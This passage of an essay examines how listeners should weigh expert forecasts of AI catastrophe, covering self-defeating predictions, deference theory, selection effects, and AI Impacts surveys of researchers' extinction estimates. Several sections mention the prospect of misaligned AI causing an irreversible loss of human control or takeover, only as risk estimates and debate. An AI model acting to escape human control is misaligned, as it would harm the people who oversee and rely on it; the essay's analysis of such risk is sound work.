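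An expert who announces a 50% risk is wrong, because the risk then falls to 20%. Announcing 20% is also wrong, because people relax and the risk goes back up to 38%. But announcing 31.25% leads to a risk of 31.25%. This is a fixed point, a value that a function leaves unchanged. An expert who didn't know the formula could approach it by trial and error, each time announcing the risk that the last announcement had produced: 50%, 20%, 38%, 27%, 34% and so on.

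Grunberg and Modigliani relied on a theorem in topology that guarantees a fixed point under certain conditions. Three decades later, Grunberg wrote in *Predictability and Reflexivity* (1986) that most self-defeating public predictions have, at least in concept, one or more correct alternatives. The theorem requires the response to be continuous, but government responses are not always continuous. Suppose a government does nothing about any announced risk below 30%, which leaves the true risk at 50%, and acts decisively at 30% or above, which cuts the true risk to 20%. Then every announcement is wrong, because any figure below 30% is too low and any figure of 30% or more is too high.

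The expert can make an accurate announcement if the government's response is uncertain. If there is a two-thirds chance that the government will act on an announcement of 30%, the risk is two-thirds of 20% plus one-third of 50%, which is 30%. But in general, an accurate announcement is not guaranteed to exist. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) studied markets under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster uses a very narrow class of data.

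Even when a correct announcement exists, an expert who cares more about survival than about accuracy has a motive to exaggerate. In the example with the formula, announcing 31.25% results in a risk of 31.25%, while announcing 50% results in a risk of 20%. Listeners who know about this motive will discount what they hear.

An expert can avoid this problem honestly by giving two estimates, one of the risk if nobody takes extra precautions and one of the risk all things considered, including the precautions people will probably take. The expert in the example could truthfully announce "50% if nobody takes care", and this would remain true even if people responded by taking care, because it is conditional. The second estimate still has to account for how people will respond, including to the announcement.

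### Optimism that relies on other people's caution

In 2019 AI Impacts interviewed five people who were relatively optimistic about AI risk: the computer scientist Ernest Davis, the economist Robin Hanson, and the AI researchers Paul Christiano, Rohin Shah and Adam Gleave. Bergal (2020) reports in *Takeaways from safety by default interviews* that their optimism often came from a belief that AGI will arrive gradually and that people will fix its problems as they find them. This optimism assumes that people will take precautions, so it gives a listener much less reason to think that AI would be safe if they didn't.

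Christiano, who then worked on safety at OpenAI, is the clearest case. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he guessed that failure to align AI (to build systems that are at least trying to do what people want) makes the future 10% worse in expectation. He put the odds at two to one that there was a non-trivial problem to solve. If we treat his 10% as a chance of losing everything, these two guesses imply a loss of about 15% in the cases where the problem is real. So he was optimistic mainly because he expected people to deal with a problem that he thought probably existed. (He also warned that all his numbers were made up and would come out differently if anyone asked again.)

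He described several "saving throws", a term from role-playing games for a last chance to avoid disaster. There might be no problem, people might cope with it just by trying, researchers might solve it on paper in advance, or people might refuse to build systems that would destroy everything they valued. He noted that these chances are correlated, because a society too incompetent to solve the problem is also less likely to coordinate against building the systems.

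He also thought that a thousand people working full-time for twenty years might cut the 10% to 5%, so one more person could remove about a thousandth of those five points, or one part in 20,000 of the future's value. He considered that worth the effort. A listener who took his 10% as a reason to relax would have drawn the opposite conclusion from his. His guess that the risk could be halved suggests a ratio of 2 for the left side of the model's condition, slightly below the invented 2.5. With a ratio of 2, optimism from the poorly informed experts is still bad news for the listener at 40%, and optimism from the better-informed ones is still good news.

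In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019), Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, gave about a 90% chance that AI would not cause human extinction by working against people. He said this held "even without any additional intervention from current longtermists", people who put great weight on humanity's far future and, in this context, work to reduce the risk. But he still expected everyone else to take plenty of care. His main reason was that AI researchers would correct safety problems instead of patching over them and releasing the system again. He added that companies would be careful because extinction would be as bad for them as for anyone. As an example, he said that someone noticed AI systems were unfair and a great deal of research into fairness followed.

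Kruel had asked in effect about a world where nobody had proved the system safe. Shah was asked about a world without extra help from one particular group, so his 90% and Hayes's "zero" are answers to different questions. Shah's condition also changed as people repeated it. Commenters on *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism* pointed out that the interviewer had asked about things going well "without additional intervention by us doing safety research", while the post reported a chance of AI being safe "without additional intervention", which could mean intervention by anyone. Shah replied that the version about longtermists was the best one. He also advised against taking the number too seriously, since on another day he might have said 80% or 95%.

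The condition matters because two experts can sound equally optimistic while expecting different precautions. Suppose both put the overall risk at 10%. The first thinks there is a 50% chance that AI is dangerous, but expects strong precautions, which leave a 20% chance of catastrophe in that case. The second thinks there is only a 20% chance that AI is dangerous, but expects weak precautions, which leave a 50% chance. If precautions turn out to be weak, the first expert's risk estimate rises to 25%. If they turn out to be strong, the second's falls to 4%. A listener who hears "10%" from the first expert and decides that precautions are unnecessary undermines the estimate, because it assumed strong precautions.

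Rohin Shah came close to saying this in his newsletter's summary of four of the interviews. He wrote that he would be more worried if the risk was real and not everyone agreed it was by the time powerful AI existed. He did not worry much about developers racing each other, because going a little faster would gain each of them a little power but slightly raise the risk of extinction, which he thought was not worth it for any of them. That argument works only for developers who believe in the risk, because one who puts it near zero would expect racing to bring extra power and no added danger.

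Bergal thought a major crux was whether people would fix problems properly. She had the impression that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group known for its pessimism, expected people to have incentives to hack around problems and redeploy. Some of the optimists' remarks supported the pessimists on this point. Gleave expected AI researchers to solve the safety problems eventually, but thought the field had become almost "obsessed with producing flashy results" and would not put much effort into reliability until it faced strong outside pressure. Bergal also noticed that many of the reasons for optimism were not technical, and that economists or sociologists might be better placed to judge some of them.

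Hanson thought that perhaps a hundred people should be working on AI risk, and that most effort would be wasted until the problem was clearer. He worried that the subject's thousands of "fans" would meanwhile confidently predict doom, and that when no doom came, the public would learn to ignore the arguments. A successful warning can have the same result, because if precautions prevent a disaster, people see only that it did not happen, just as they would if the warning had been mistaken.

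### Optimistic now, worried later

The model assumes that experts who are optimistic when the listener hears them will still be optimistic when precautions matter. Christiano doubted this. As Bergal (2019) summarises his view, there was no good evidence yet for confident pessimism, so people who were unworried might still become worried as human-level AI got closer. He thought that if AI was dangerous, stronger evidence would probably appear, and that a clearer case would let more people act on it. He said he might become almost as pessimistic as MIRI if the problem turned out to be impossible to solve *and* nobody could ever make a better case for this than MIRI already could.

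This expectation can reverse the model's answer. Suppose that, in the dangerous case, poorly informed experts who are optimistic today have an 80% chance of becoming worried in time to take strong precautions. The chance of catastrophe after optimism in that case is then 26% instead of 50%, and optimism lowers the estimate of the listener at 40% from 9.4% to 8.7%. The break-even point is a chance of about 52% that these experts will change their minds in time. Below that, their present optimism still raises the estimate. Timing matters a great deal, because precautions that take ten years to develop are little use to someone who becomes worried a year before the danger arrives.

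Shah has kept much of his optimism. When Rob Wiblin interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast in December 2025, Shah was head of AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, and he still expected people to foresee many of the problems and deal with them. He took little comfort from how well current methods control current systems, because the problems that first worried him would come with more capable ones. But he had never found a convincing argument that catastrophe was likely. He also thought the danger plausible enough to justify a lot of work, and that work was his job. The model links optimism to weak precaution, but Shah's optimism doesn't fit that pattern, so it should alarm a listener less than the same opinion from someone who thinks the work is pointless.

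Christiano has become much more worried. In September 2026, Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* described him as a longstanding believer that AI would be made safe, and quoted him as now seeing "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. He was joining the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit behind OpenAI. His shift away from optimism as AI advanced fits his own 2019 prediction, but it's weak support because he had worked on the problem for years, and the prediction mattered most for people who had not.

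In lectures in Toronto that November, he gave both kinds of estimate. He said the chance of an AI takeover would be "something like a coin flip" if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could. He hoped the real probability was much lower because people would not do that, but he thought the risk remained "exceptionally high" even with realistic policy responses (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). He kept the condition in interviews too. Zvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, summarises his view as a 50% chance of disaster "if we press ahead as fast as we can".

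His 10% of 2019 and his coin flip of 2026 measure different things. The first was a loss of expected value from alignment failures, given the precautions he then expected. The second is the chance of a takeover if developers take the fastest route. His view has plainly changed a lot, but subtracting one figure from the other would overstate how much. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde* (2026) reports that in September he gave a 15% chance of catastrophic loss of control within three years. That is compatible with the coin flip if he expected developers to slow down, or much of the danger to come after those three years.

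The same newspaper reports that Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who organised the lectures, found Christiano's warning terrifying. Hinton said he would repeat it to a group of government leaders two days later and see how they reacted. Christiano's coin-flip estimate did not depend on what those leaders decided, but any all-things-considered estimate of the risk had to include a guess about their decision.

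## How much weight an expert's opinion deserves

Applying the worked model to real AI researchers requires judging how closely their opinions track the actual danger. Philosophers treat the general problem as one of deference, which means adopting an expert's credence, wholly or in part, because the expert holds it.

### Letting someone else decide

The most natural rule for deferring to an expert, which philosophers call Reflection, says that if you learn she puts the risk at 10%, you should put it at 10% too. In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) explain why this fails for experts who doubt their own expertise. Suppose you want to adopt the opinions of whichever of two researchers is the better judge of AI risk, but you don't know which one that is. One of them is only 70% sure that she is the better judge. If you suppose that she is, and adopt all her opinions,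 you have to be only 70% sure of something you have just taken as certain. The laws of probability don't allow that, so nobody who follows Reflection can defer to a researcher with any self-doubt, although people plainly can defer to such researchers.

A popular revised rule is to adopt the opinions the expert would have after learning that she is the expert. Dorst and colleagues show that this rule is too lenient. Suppose that exactly one of two claims is true and that the expert always gives the false one a probability of 80%. Someone undecided between the claims can satisfy the revised rule while knowing that the expert would lose every bet.

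They propose instead that you defer to someone if you would rather make any decision using their opinions than using your own. They compare this to giving someone power of attorney. The expert supplies only the probabilities, and the values remain yours. So you could accept a company founder's estimate of the risk from AI and still reject the founder's decision to build it, since the founder may stand to gain more than you do. (Levinstein and others have since studied delegates whose values differ from one's own. Herrmann, Chari and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, ask when an AI system's values are close enough to a person's to justify letting it decide.)

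Dorst and colleagues prove that their proposal is equivalent to a condition they call Total Trust. It requires that if you learn the expert's estimate of any quantity is at least some number, your own estimate must then be at least that number too, and the same holds for "at most". They also prove that you defer to an expert in this sense exactly when you expect the expert's estimates to be more accurate than yours by every reasonable measure of accuracy.

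Most experts deserve this trust only on some questions. You might trust a weather forecaster about tomorrow's rain but not about whether to throw out last weekend's bananas. *Local Trust*, a post in Levinstein's series explaining the paper, describes a forecaster, Alice, and a listener who thinks rain is 40% likely. If Alice says 75%, the listener moves to 70%, because she is slightly overconfident when she gives that figure. The listener would still do better to let Alice decide whether to bet on rain than to decide without her, but would do best to hear her forecast and then bet using 70%. Similarly, a listener can consider an AI researcher the better judge of AI risk without adopting the researcher's exact estimate.

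How much a listener should defer to an expert depends on how reliable the expert is compared with the listener. Showing that AI researchers are unreliable about existential risk is not enough to justify ignoring them, because the listener may be even less reliable.

### Expertise in the wrong field

Skill at building AI systems doesn't imply skill at predicting their effects on society. Whether AI causes a catastrophe depends partly on how companies, armies and governments use it, and computer scientists have no special training in that.

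AI researchers know something about what AI systems can do, and the systems' effects depend on that. A listener can therefore defer to researchers on what people will be able to build, but not on how well society would cope with it. Suppose the listener sees an 80% chance that people will build AI powerful enough to cause an existential catastrophe, and a 20% chance that it causes one if they do. The listener's risk estimate is 16%. A researcher puts these chances at 40% and 5%, for a total of 2%. If the listener adopts only the researcher's first number, their estimate falls to 8%.

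The listener can make this division only if the researcher says where the optimism comes from, because "2%" alone doesn't show it. The division also makes sense only if the listener's 20% is worth keeping. A listener who knows no more about governments than the researcher does has little reason to prefer their own guess, unless they have thought about the question for longer. The listener may have, since surveys have found that some AI researchers haven't studied the arguments for concern.

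### Ten optimists or one

Suppose any one researcher is 1.5 times as likely to be optimistic if AI is safe as if it is dangerous. A listener who thinks there is a 40% chance that AI is dangerous asks ten researchers, and all ten are optimistic. If the ten formed their opinions independently, their likelihood ratios multiply to about 58, and the listener's estimate of the chance of danger falls to about 1%. If all ten are repeating a single judgement, they count as one opinion, and the estimate falls only to about 31%.

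Listeners seldom know whether experts reached their views independently or copied them, and even a slight chance of copying matters a lot. Suppose each researcher is optimistic with probability 90% if AI is safe and 60% if it is dangerous, which gives the ratio of 1.5. If the listener allows a 10% chance that all ten are repeating one judgement, their unanimous optimism leaves the credence in danger at about 10%, instead of the 1% it would be if they were known to be independent. Unanimity is itself a reason to suspect copying, because if AI is dangerous, ten independent researchers would all be optimistic less than 1% of the time, whereas ten researchers repeating one judgement would all be optimistic 60% of the time.

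Optimism is weaker evidence of safety when experts copy it from one another, but those who copy it are no more careful than those who reach it independently. If ten people pick up their optimism from one colleague, all ten still see no need for precaution. If the experts all repeat one judgement, and precautions work as in the worked model, their optimism raises the listener's risk estimate from 15.2% to 15.4%, because the loss of precaution slightly outweighs the weak evidence of safety.

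Experts sometimes agree because they have checked a colleague's argument rather than copied it. Such a check adds evidence, because the argument could have failed it. Ten researchers who rely on the same experiment have only that one experiment as evidence, but it may be strong evidence.

The worry about copying applies to pessimists too. *Dangers of deference* (2022), a LessWrong post by someone who works to reduce AI risk, warns that a group whose members often defer to one another will count the same evidence several times. People make this worse by choosing whom to defer to based on how many others already do.

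### Who becomes an expert

A selection effect is a distortion caused by hearing from an unrepresentative sample of people. People who think AI is safe may be more likely to build it, and people who think it is dangerous may be more likely to study its safety. If so, opinion among AI developers is skewed toward optimism and opinion among safety researchers toward pessimism.

Suppose that 70% of people who understand AI would be unworried if it were safe, and 40% would be unworried if it were dangerous. Suppose also that the unworried are four times as likely as the worried to take jobs building AI, and the worried are ten times as likely as the unworried to take jobs in AI safety. These figures are invented. The next table shows how hearing an optimist from each group would change the estimate of a listener who initially puts the chance that AI is dangerous at 40%.

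| Optimist | Chance of optimism if AI is safe | Chance of optimism if AI is dangerous | Likelihood ratio | Credence in danger afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone who understands AI | 70% | 40% | 1.75 | 28% |
| Somebody who builds AI | 90% | 73% | 1.24 | 35% |
| AI safety researcher | 19% | 6% | 3.0 | 18% |

An AI builder's optimism carries little weight because most builders would be optimistic whether or not AI was dangerous. By the same arithmetic, a builder's worry is strong evidence of danger and would raise the listener's credence in it from 40% to 65%. People who disagree with most of their own group deserve extra attention, which counts in favour of Shah's optimism, although he works for a company that builds AI.

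Incentives can also make an expert's statement weaker evidence. Employees of an AI company may have salaries and shares that depend on the public's trust in AI, while a safety researcher's funding and standing depend on the danger being real. People are more likely to say something they have an incentive to say, whether or not it is true, which brings the likelihood ratio closer to 1. That is a reason to give the statement less weight, but not usually a reason to believe the opposite. The exception is when the incentive grows with the danger. If a company would reassure the public more strongly when it had something to hide, strong reassurance could be evidence of danger.

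All this applies to groups. A listener who knows a particular expert well should rely mostly on that knowledge instead. For example, someone who joined an AI company at 22 for the money and formed an opinion on existential risk ten years later wasn't selected for that opinion.

### Bad reasons and stated zeros

An optimist who gives an irrelevant argument deserves less weight than one who gives none, because listeners can still suppose that the second has a good reason. After Hayes gave his argument about emotions, readers who thought it irrelevant could less easily suppose that he had a good reason.

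A listener who decides that an argument misses the point is relying on their own understanding of AI, even though deference was supposed to make up for the gaps in that understanding. *Epistemic deference*, a short web essay, suggests that deference makes sense only for people who don't know the "full story". Anyone who knows it is already an expert of sorts and can judge the arguments without considering who made them. But the full story includes the reasoning behind other people's positions. One poor answer to an emailed questionnaire shows only a small part of Hayes's reasoning, so his readers were justified in trusting him less but not in treating his opinion as worthless.

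His "zero" deserves less weight for a separate reason. A person is well calibrated if, for example, about 10% of the things they call 10% likely happen. To be well calibrated about zeros, a person must assign them only to things that never happen, and few people are that reliable about a technology that doesn't exist yet. Under Total Trust, if an expert gives something a probability of zero, anyone who defers to the expert has to become certain it won't happen.

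Overconfidence of this kind matters more for some decisions than for others. Suppose a listener puts the risk at 15% and expects an expert to answer either zero or 25%, with equal probability. The listener thinks the expert's answers are informative but too low, and would revise the estimate to 1% after hearing zero and to 29% after hearing 25%. Suppose also that a precaution would certainly prevent a catastrophe, at a cost of 10% of what the catastrophe would destroy. Acting alone, the listener would always pay the 10%. The listener should let the expert decide instead, because the expert would pay only after answering 25%, which lowers the expected cost to 5.5%, including losses from catastrophes that occur after a mistaken zero.

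If taking the precaution means losing only 0.5%, the listener should decide alone. An expert who puts the risk at zero refuses any precaution that involves a loss, and following this expert raises the expected loss from 0.5% to 0.75%. Such an expert can therefore be a bad guide to precautions that involve small losses and still be useful when the losses are larger.

### Discounting pessimists too

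A determined pessimist can use these discounts to dismiss every optimistic expert, on the grounds that one works in the wrong field, another is repeating a colleague, a third owns shares and a fourth gave a poor reason. Optimists can object that this makes the pessimist's view unfalsifiable, because no expert opinion could change it.

Conservation of expected evidence helps determine how much weight to give the opinions of people who build AI. Listeners who would be alarmed by a worried builder can't completely ignore calm ones, so they have to decide how much to discount builders' opinions before hearing any of them.

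The theorem doesn't compare one expert with another, so listeners also have to apply the same standards to both sides. Anyone who ignores Hayes's views on social effects because he is a computer scientist should give no more weight to the worries of a physicist such as Stephen Hawking. The usual reply to Hawking, that no real experts shared his concern, also discounted his view because he worked in the wrong field.

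In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel (2022) argued that people shouldn't defer to Yudkowsky, a leading pessimist, more than to anyone else who is smart and has thought about AI risk for a long time. Yudkowsky had begun to say publicly that misaligned AI was virtually certain to kill everyone. Garfinkel put the existential risk from misaligned AI this century at a low to middle single-digit percentage.

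Garfinkel's evidence was Yudkowsky's record of forecasts. As late as 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology to arrive by 2010 and to cause human extinction by default. In 2001 he apparently expected his own small team to build an AI that would surpass humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate with Hanson, he imagined a few programmers in a basement using little computing power to write an AI that would soon rewrite itself and take over the world. Garfinkel thought the importance that data and computing power later had fitted Hanson's side better, although Hanson had not foreseen modern AI methods either.

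Garfinkel called these examples cherry-picked. After a long discussion under the post, he added that he had used the first ones that came to mind and had given too little support to his main claim about how much to defer. He held a pessimist to the standard that pessimists apply to optimists, but he had not decided beforehand which forecasts would count. A fairer test would fix a list of forecasts in advance and score several people on it, including some optimists. Garfinkel still thought the nanotechnology forecast was revealing, because it so resembled Yudkowsky's later forecast about AI.

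Garfinkel also rejected two common reasons for deferring to Yudkowsky. Being early to an idea doesn't make someone the best judge of it. The first person to take a theory seriously may be attached to it, or may have believed it before the evidence justified doing so. Having a large influence doesn't make someone's opinions more reliable either. Garfinkel imagined that Yudkowsky had never published anything and that a freak magnetic storm had put the same ideas into his would-be readers' heads. Yudkowsky would then have had no influence, but his opinions would be just as reliable.

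The AI researcher Richard Ngo disagreed with Garfinkel in the comments. He thought that anyone who says something new will end up with a mixed record, and that most people with cleaner records have them because they never made a big claim. He agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident, but would still give his view substantial weight after correcting for this. He argued that halving Yudkowsky's confidence would change few decisions about which work to fund.

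Shah replied that the numbers can matter a great deal. If AI is 99.99% likely to kill everyone, then preventing an engineered pandemic saves humanity's future in only one case in 10,000. If AI is less than 50% likely to do so, the same work loses less than half its value. Shah's reply matters most to someone who has to divide a budget. Ngo's approach suits someone who wants to know which arguments to study, because an optimist who says "zero" may still have noticed something that other people have missed.

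### Deferring more, and deferring less

Garfinkel thought people might do better to give a lot of weight to the average view of smart people who had spent a reasonable amount of time on AI risk. He considered this far from ideal, partly because selection effects might make that group too worried. His suggestion is close to epistemic modesty, the position that people shouldn't favour a judgement merely because it is their own. A modest person moves towards the average of other people's views, perhaps weighted by expertise, whereas a deferential person may simply agree with one expert.

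The case for modesty is that a listener who thinks Hayes has missed something knows that Hayes thinks the same of them, and on most subjects the person who has spent a career studying them is more likely to be right. Forecasting tournaments test whether that holds for predictions about AI. Averaging people's estimates also cancels some individual errors, as long as they didn't all make the same ones.

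Modesty still leaves a lot to individual judgement. Somebody has to decide whose opinions go into the average, and a panel of AI builders will give a different answer from a panel of safety researchers. The kind of average matters too. If one expert says 1% and another says 30%, the ordinary average is 15.5%, but the geometric mean of the odds, another standard method, gives about 6%.

*Dangers of deference* argues against deferring to experts. People who adopt an expert's opinion don't also gain the detailed knowledge behind it, so they can't revise it properly when something changes. Someone who accepted Hayes's opinion in 2012 had no way to tell which later developments in AI should worry them. People who defer also have less reason to look for new information, so the whole group learns less.

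A sequel, *The problem of graceful deference* (2025), describes how this happened among people who worried about AI. When somebody asked the author in 2016 why they were studying decision theory, the author gave a technical justification, but now thinks a better answer would have begun with "Mainly because Yudkowsky has been working on that". The author believes that many people followed Yudkowsky in this way, and that as a group they put too much effort into technical research and too little into persuading everyone not to build AGI. The author also suspects that much of the apparent consensus on AGI arriving within a decade comes from people repeating one another.

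In the comments, Wei Dai, another longtime participant in these debates, questioned whether it had made sense to defer to Yudkowsky at all. Several of Yudkowsky's strategic judgements had seemed mistaken to Dai at the time, and he thought people who meant to spend their careers on AI safety could have studied those strategic questions first. The author answered that becoming an expert on even one of those questions could take a whole career, so some deference was unavoidable.

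How much to defer to an expert also depends on what the opinion will be used for. *Here are choice parts of my model of deference*, a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes several roles and argues that people with money to give away shouldn't depart recklessly from expert consensus. A researcher looking for new ideas can depart from it more freely, because an unpopular hypothesis may be worth testing even if it is probably false. A government deciding whether to require safety tests is more like the donor, since other people will suffer the consequences if it acts on an eccentric view that turns out to be wrong.

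People can avoid some of the damage from deference by being open about it. *Tools for deferring gracefully* (2025), by the same author as the two posts on the dangers of deference, recommends naming the person one is relying on and saying what would make one stop. It also recommends that anyone who adjusts a probability in response to other people's opinions state the unadjusted figure too. Suppose an AI researcher's own work suggests a 3% risk, and the researcher raises this to 8% after talking with more worried colleagues. A listener who plans to ask those colleagues too should use the 3%, because the 8% already includes their opinions, but one who will hear from nobody else should use the 8%.

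## What surveys of AI researchers show

Both sides in the 2012 argument assumed that AI researchers were optimists. Three named respondents were too few to establish that, and larger surveys suggest that many researchers now see a substantial risk.

AI Impacts has surveyed authors from leading AI conferences and journals since 2016. It ran its fourth survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article from the Hungarian financial press, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power was 10%, and the mean was 18.3%.

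AI Impacts worded the question in three ways, and 1,489 people answered one of them. Of these, 51% gave the outcome at least a 10% chance, and 26% gave it at least a 25% chance. Finin had told Kruel 0.1%, so about half of these respondents gave an estimate at least 100 times his, even though Kruel had asked the more alarming question, about AI that nobody had proved safe.

In the previous survey, from 2023, 68% of researchers thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). But 48% of these net optimists still saw at least a 5% chance of something as bad as extinction, and 59% of the net pessimists saw at least a 5% chance of something extremely good. AI Impacts concluded that there were few confident optimists or pessimists. A researcher who says AI will probably turn out very well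 may also think there is a one in ten chance of catastrophe.

Most of the researchers were not complacent either, since 72% of them wanted more research on AI safety in the 2024 survey. But they disagreed about slowing AI development, another precaution. Asked which global pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose a faster pace, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one. The share who chose a much slower pace had risen from 5% to 9%. These researchers agree on only one kind of precaution, whereas worried experts in the worked model bring about strong precautions of every kind.

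### Is a 5% chance optimistic?

The best-known figure, a median of 5%, comes from the 2023 AI Impacts survey, which 2,778 researchers answered. AI Impacts asked 1,321 people the general question, quoted in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), about the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction" or similar disempowerment. In January 2024, headlines presented this as a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

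A researcher who answers 5% sounds optimistic in thinking that humanity will almost certainly avoid existential catastrophe, but an engineer who gave a bridge a 5% chance of collapsing would want it closed. Whether the median researcher of 2023 was an optimist depends on how low an estimate must be to count as optimistic, and people who already have a view of the risk tend to use their own estimate as the cutoff.

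Suppose one listener puts existential risk at 0.1% and another puts it at 50%. Each then combines their own estimate with the median researcher's, giving both equal weight, by taking the geometric mean of the odds.

| Listener's estimate | After hearing a median of 5% | After hearing a median of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| 50% | 19% | 25% |

The same survey raises one listener's estimate by a factor of seven or ten and cuts the other's by half or more. Only the second listener, who finds the experts reassuring, could share the gloomy commenter's worry that reassuring experts will take too little care. That worry is weaker here than it was for Kruel's three respondents, because 72% of the surveyed researchers want more safety research.

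The median hides a great deal of disagreement. The mean answer to the general question in 2023 was 16.2%, more than three times the median. The half of respondents with the lower answers can't have averaged more than 5%, so the other half must have averaged at least 27%. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), which compares these answers with the output of AI systems, gives their full range as 0% to 100%. (IFLScience reported the 5% as the mean, which made the researchers sound far calmer on average than they were.)

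The mean estimate is 16.2%, which is what someone would get on average by adopting a randomly chosen respondent's estimate. The median, 5%, better describes a typical researcher and is less sensitive to people who write 50% when they have no idea. But reporting only the median leaves out the large minority whose estimates are several times higher.

The median rose from 5% to 10% between the two surveys, but concern probably didn't double, since the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Because people like round numbers, many answers are probably exactly 5% or exactly 10%, and a few people can move the median from one to the other. Across all the wordings in 2024, 51% of respondents gave an answer of 10% or more. If only 49% had, the median would have been below 10%, perhaps as low as 5%. Each survey also drew on a different set of authors, so some of the change may come from who answered.

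AI Impacts asked how likely the catastrophe was, all things considered, so these figures don't measure how dangerous AI would be without precautions. Someone who answered 5% may think AI is fairly harmless or may be counting on strong precautions.

### One outcome, several wordings

AI Impacts gave different versions of the extinction question to random groups of respondents. The general version set no time limit. A second version asked about the next 100 years, and AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) lists it as new that year. Its median was again 5%, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives its mean as 14.4%. A third version asked how likely it was that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause extinction or similar disempowerment, and its median was 10%.

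The last result is odd because losing control of AI is one way AI could cause a catastrophe, so it can't be more likely than the outcome in the general question, yet its median estimate was twice as high. Each researcher answered only one version, so no individual was inconsistent. But random groups of researchers should hold similar views, so the wording probably made the difference. Naming a cause may have made the catastrophe easier to imagine.

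Wording had larger effects on forecasts of when AI will match people. In 2024, respondents gave machines a 50% chance of doing every *task* better and more cheaply than humans by 2042, but a 50% chance of being able to take over every *occupation* only by 2098. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, and the researchers at AI Impacts don't know why the dates are 56 years apart. In 2023, respondents asked how likely machines were to do every task by certain years put the 50% date 34 years away, while those asked when a given probability would be reached put it 17 years away.

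In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, Katja Grace, who leads the organization, answered critics of the extinction wordings. She pointed out that everyone who completed the 2023 survey had answered two questions about outcomes similar to extinction, one of the three versions of the extinction question and another about "extremely bad outcomes" in general. Across the four questions, the median answer was 5% for three and 10% for the other, and the share of respondents giving at least 10% ranged from 38% to 51%. She considers it a robust finding that the median researcher sees at least a 5% chance of such an outcome.

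This is good evidence that the 5% did not come from one badly chosen phrase. It is weaker evidence against the objection that asking about extinction at all makes it seem likelier, because all four questions ask about extinction. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), objected to the survey's framing and declined to take part.

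Portfolio cites a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk when an open question asked for their main concern. Of AI Impacts' 2024 respondents, 83% thought the spread of false information through AI deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with badly chosen goals. These results are compatible with the 10% median, because someone can think a disaster has a 10% chance of happening eventually and still worry more about immediate problems. But they suggest that few researchers think about existential risk often, so many of the probability estimates may be first guesses.

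### The people who didn't answer

For the 2024 survey, AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 responses, about 10%. It then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580. The 2023 survey had a somewhat higher response rate, 15% of working addresses.

So few people replied that we can infer almost nothing about the whole group's beliefs from the answers alone. In 2024, about 760 people, or 4% of those invited, put the chance of extinction at 10% or more. The true share could be anywhere from 4%, if everyone who didn't reply would have given a lower figure, to about 96%, if they would all have given 10% or more. Narrowing that range requires assuming that the people who answered resemble those who didn't.

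AI Impacts has tested part of that assumption. In the journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues report that most groups of researchers responded to the 2023 survey at similar rates, which makes it less likely that one kind of researcher dominated the results. Similar rates don't rule out bias within a group. Among researchers at the same career stage in the same country, for example, those who worry more may be readier to spend time on a survey about AI's future. Dietterich declined to take part because he disliked the premise, and if others did the same, the published median is too high.

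Self-selection can have a large effect on survey results. The organisers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard asked their audience a version of AI Impacts' general question beforehand, and the mean answer was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' mean in 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the gap largely to who chose to attend, along with changes in the question and the two years between the surveys. AI Impacts, by contrast, started with a list of authors compiled without regard to their opinions on risk.

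*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. This is optimism about what AI will be able to do, which is different from optimism about safety. Researchers who expect AI to surpass humans soon may fear it much more than those who expect it to stay weak, so including too many optimists might raise a survey's estimate of existential risk as easily as lower it.

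### Researchers inside the AI companies

AI Impacts' sample probably leaves out the people with the most influence over precautions against AI risk. AI Impacts uses published papers to find researchers to survey, and the companies that build the most advanced systems have been publishing less at the venues it draws from.

The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, whose job at Anthropic is to align AI systems with human values, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned that week. He wrote that AI developers sincerely think it might kill everyone before the decade ends.

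The non-profit Palisade Research then released interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* (2026), a Czech report on the series, says that Geoffrey Irving compared humanity's chances to a coin toss, and that Neel Nanda put the risk of extinction at 10% or more and called that absurdly high. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts, and it acknowledges that safety teams are overrepresented and that those who agreed to be interviewed were mainly people with something to say.

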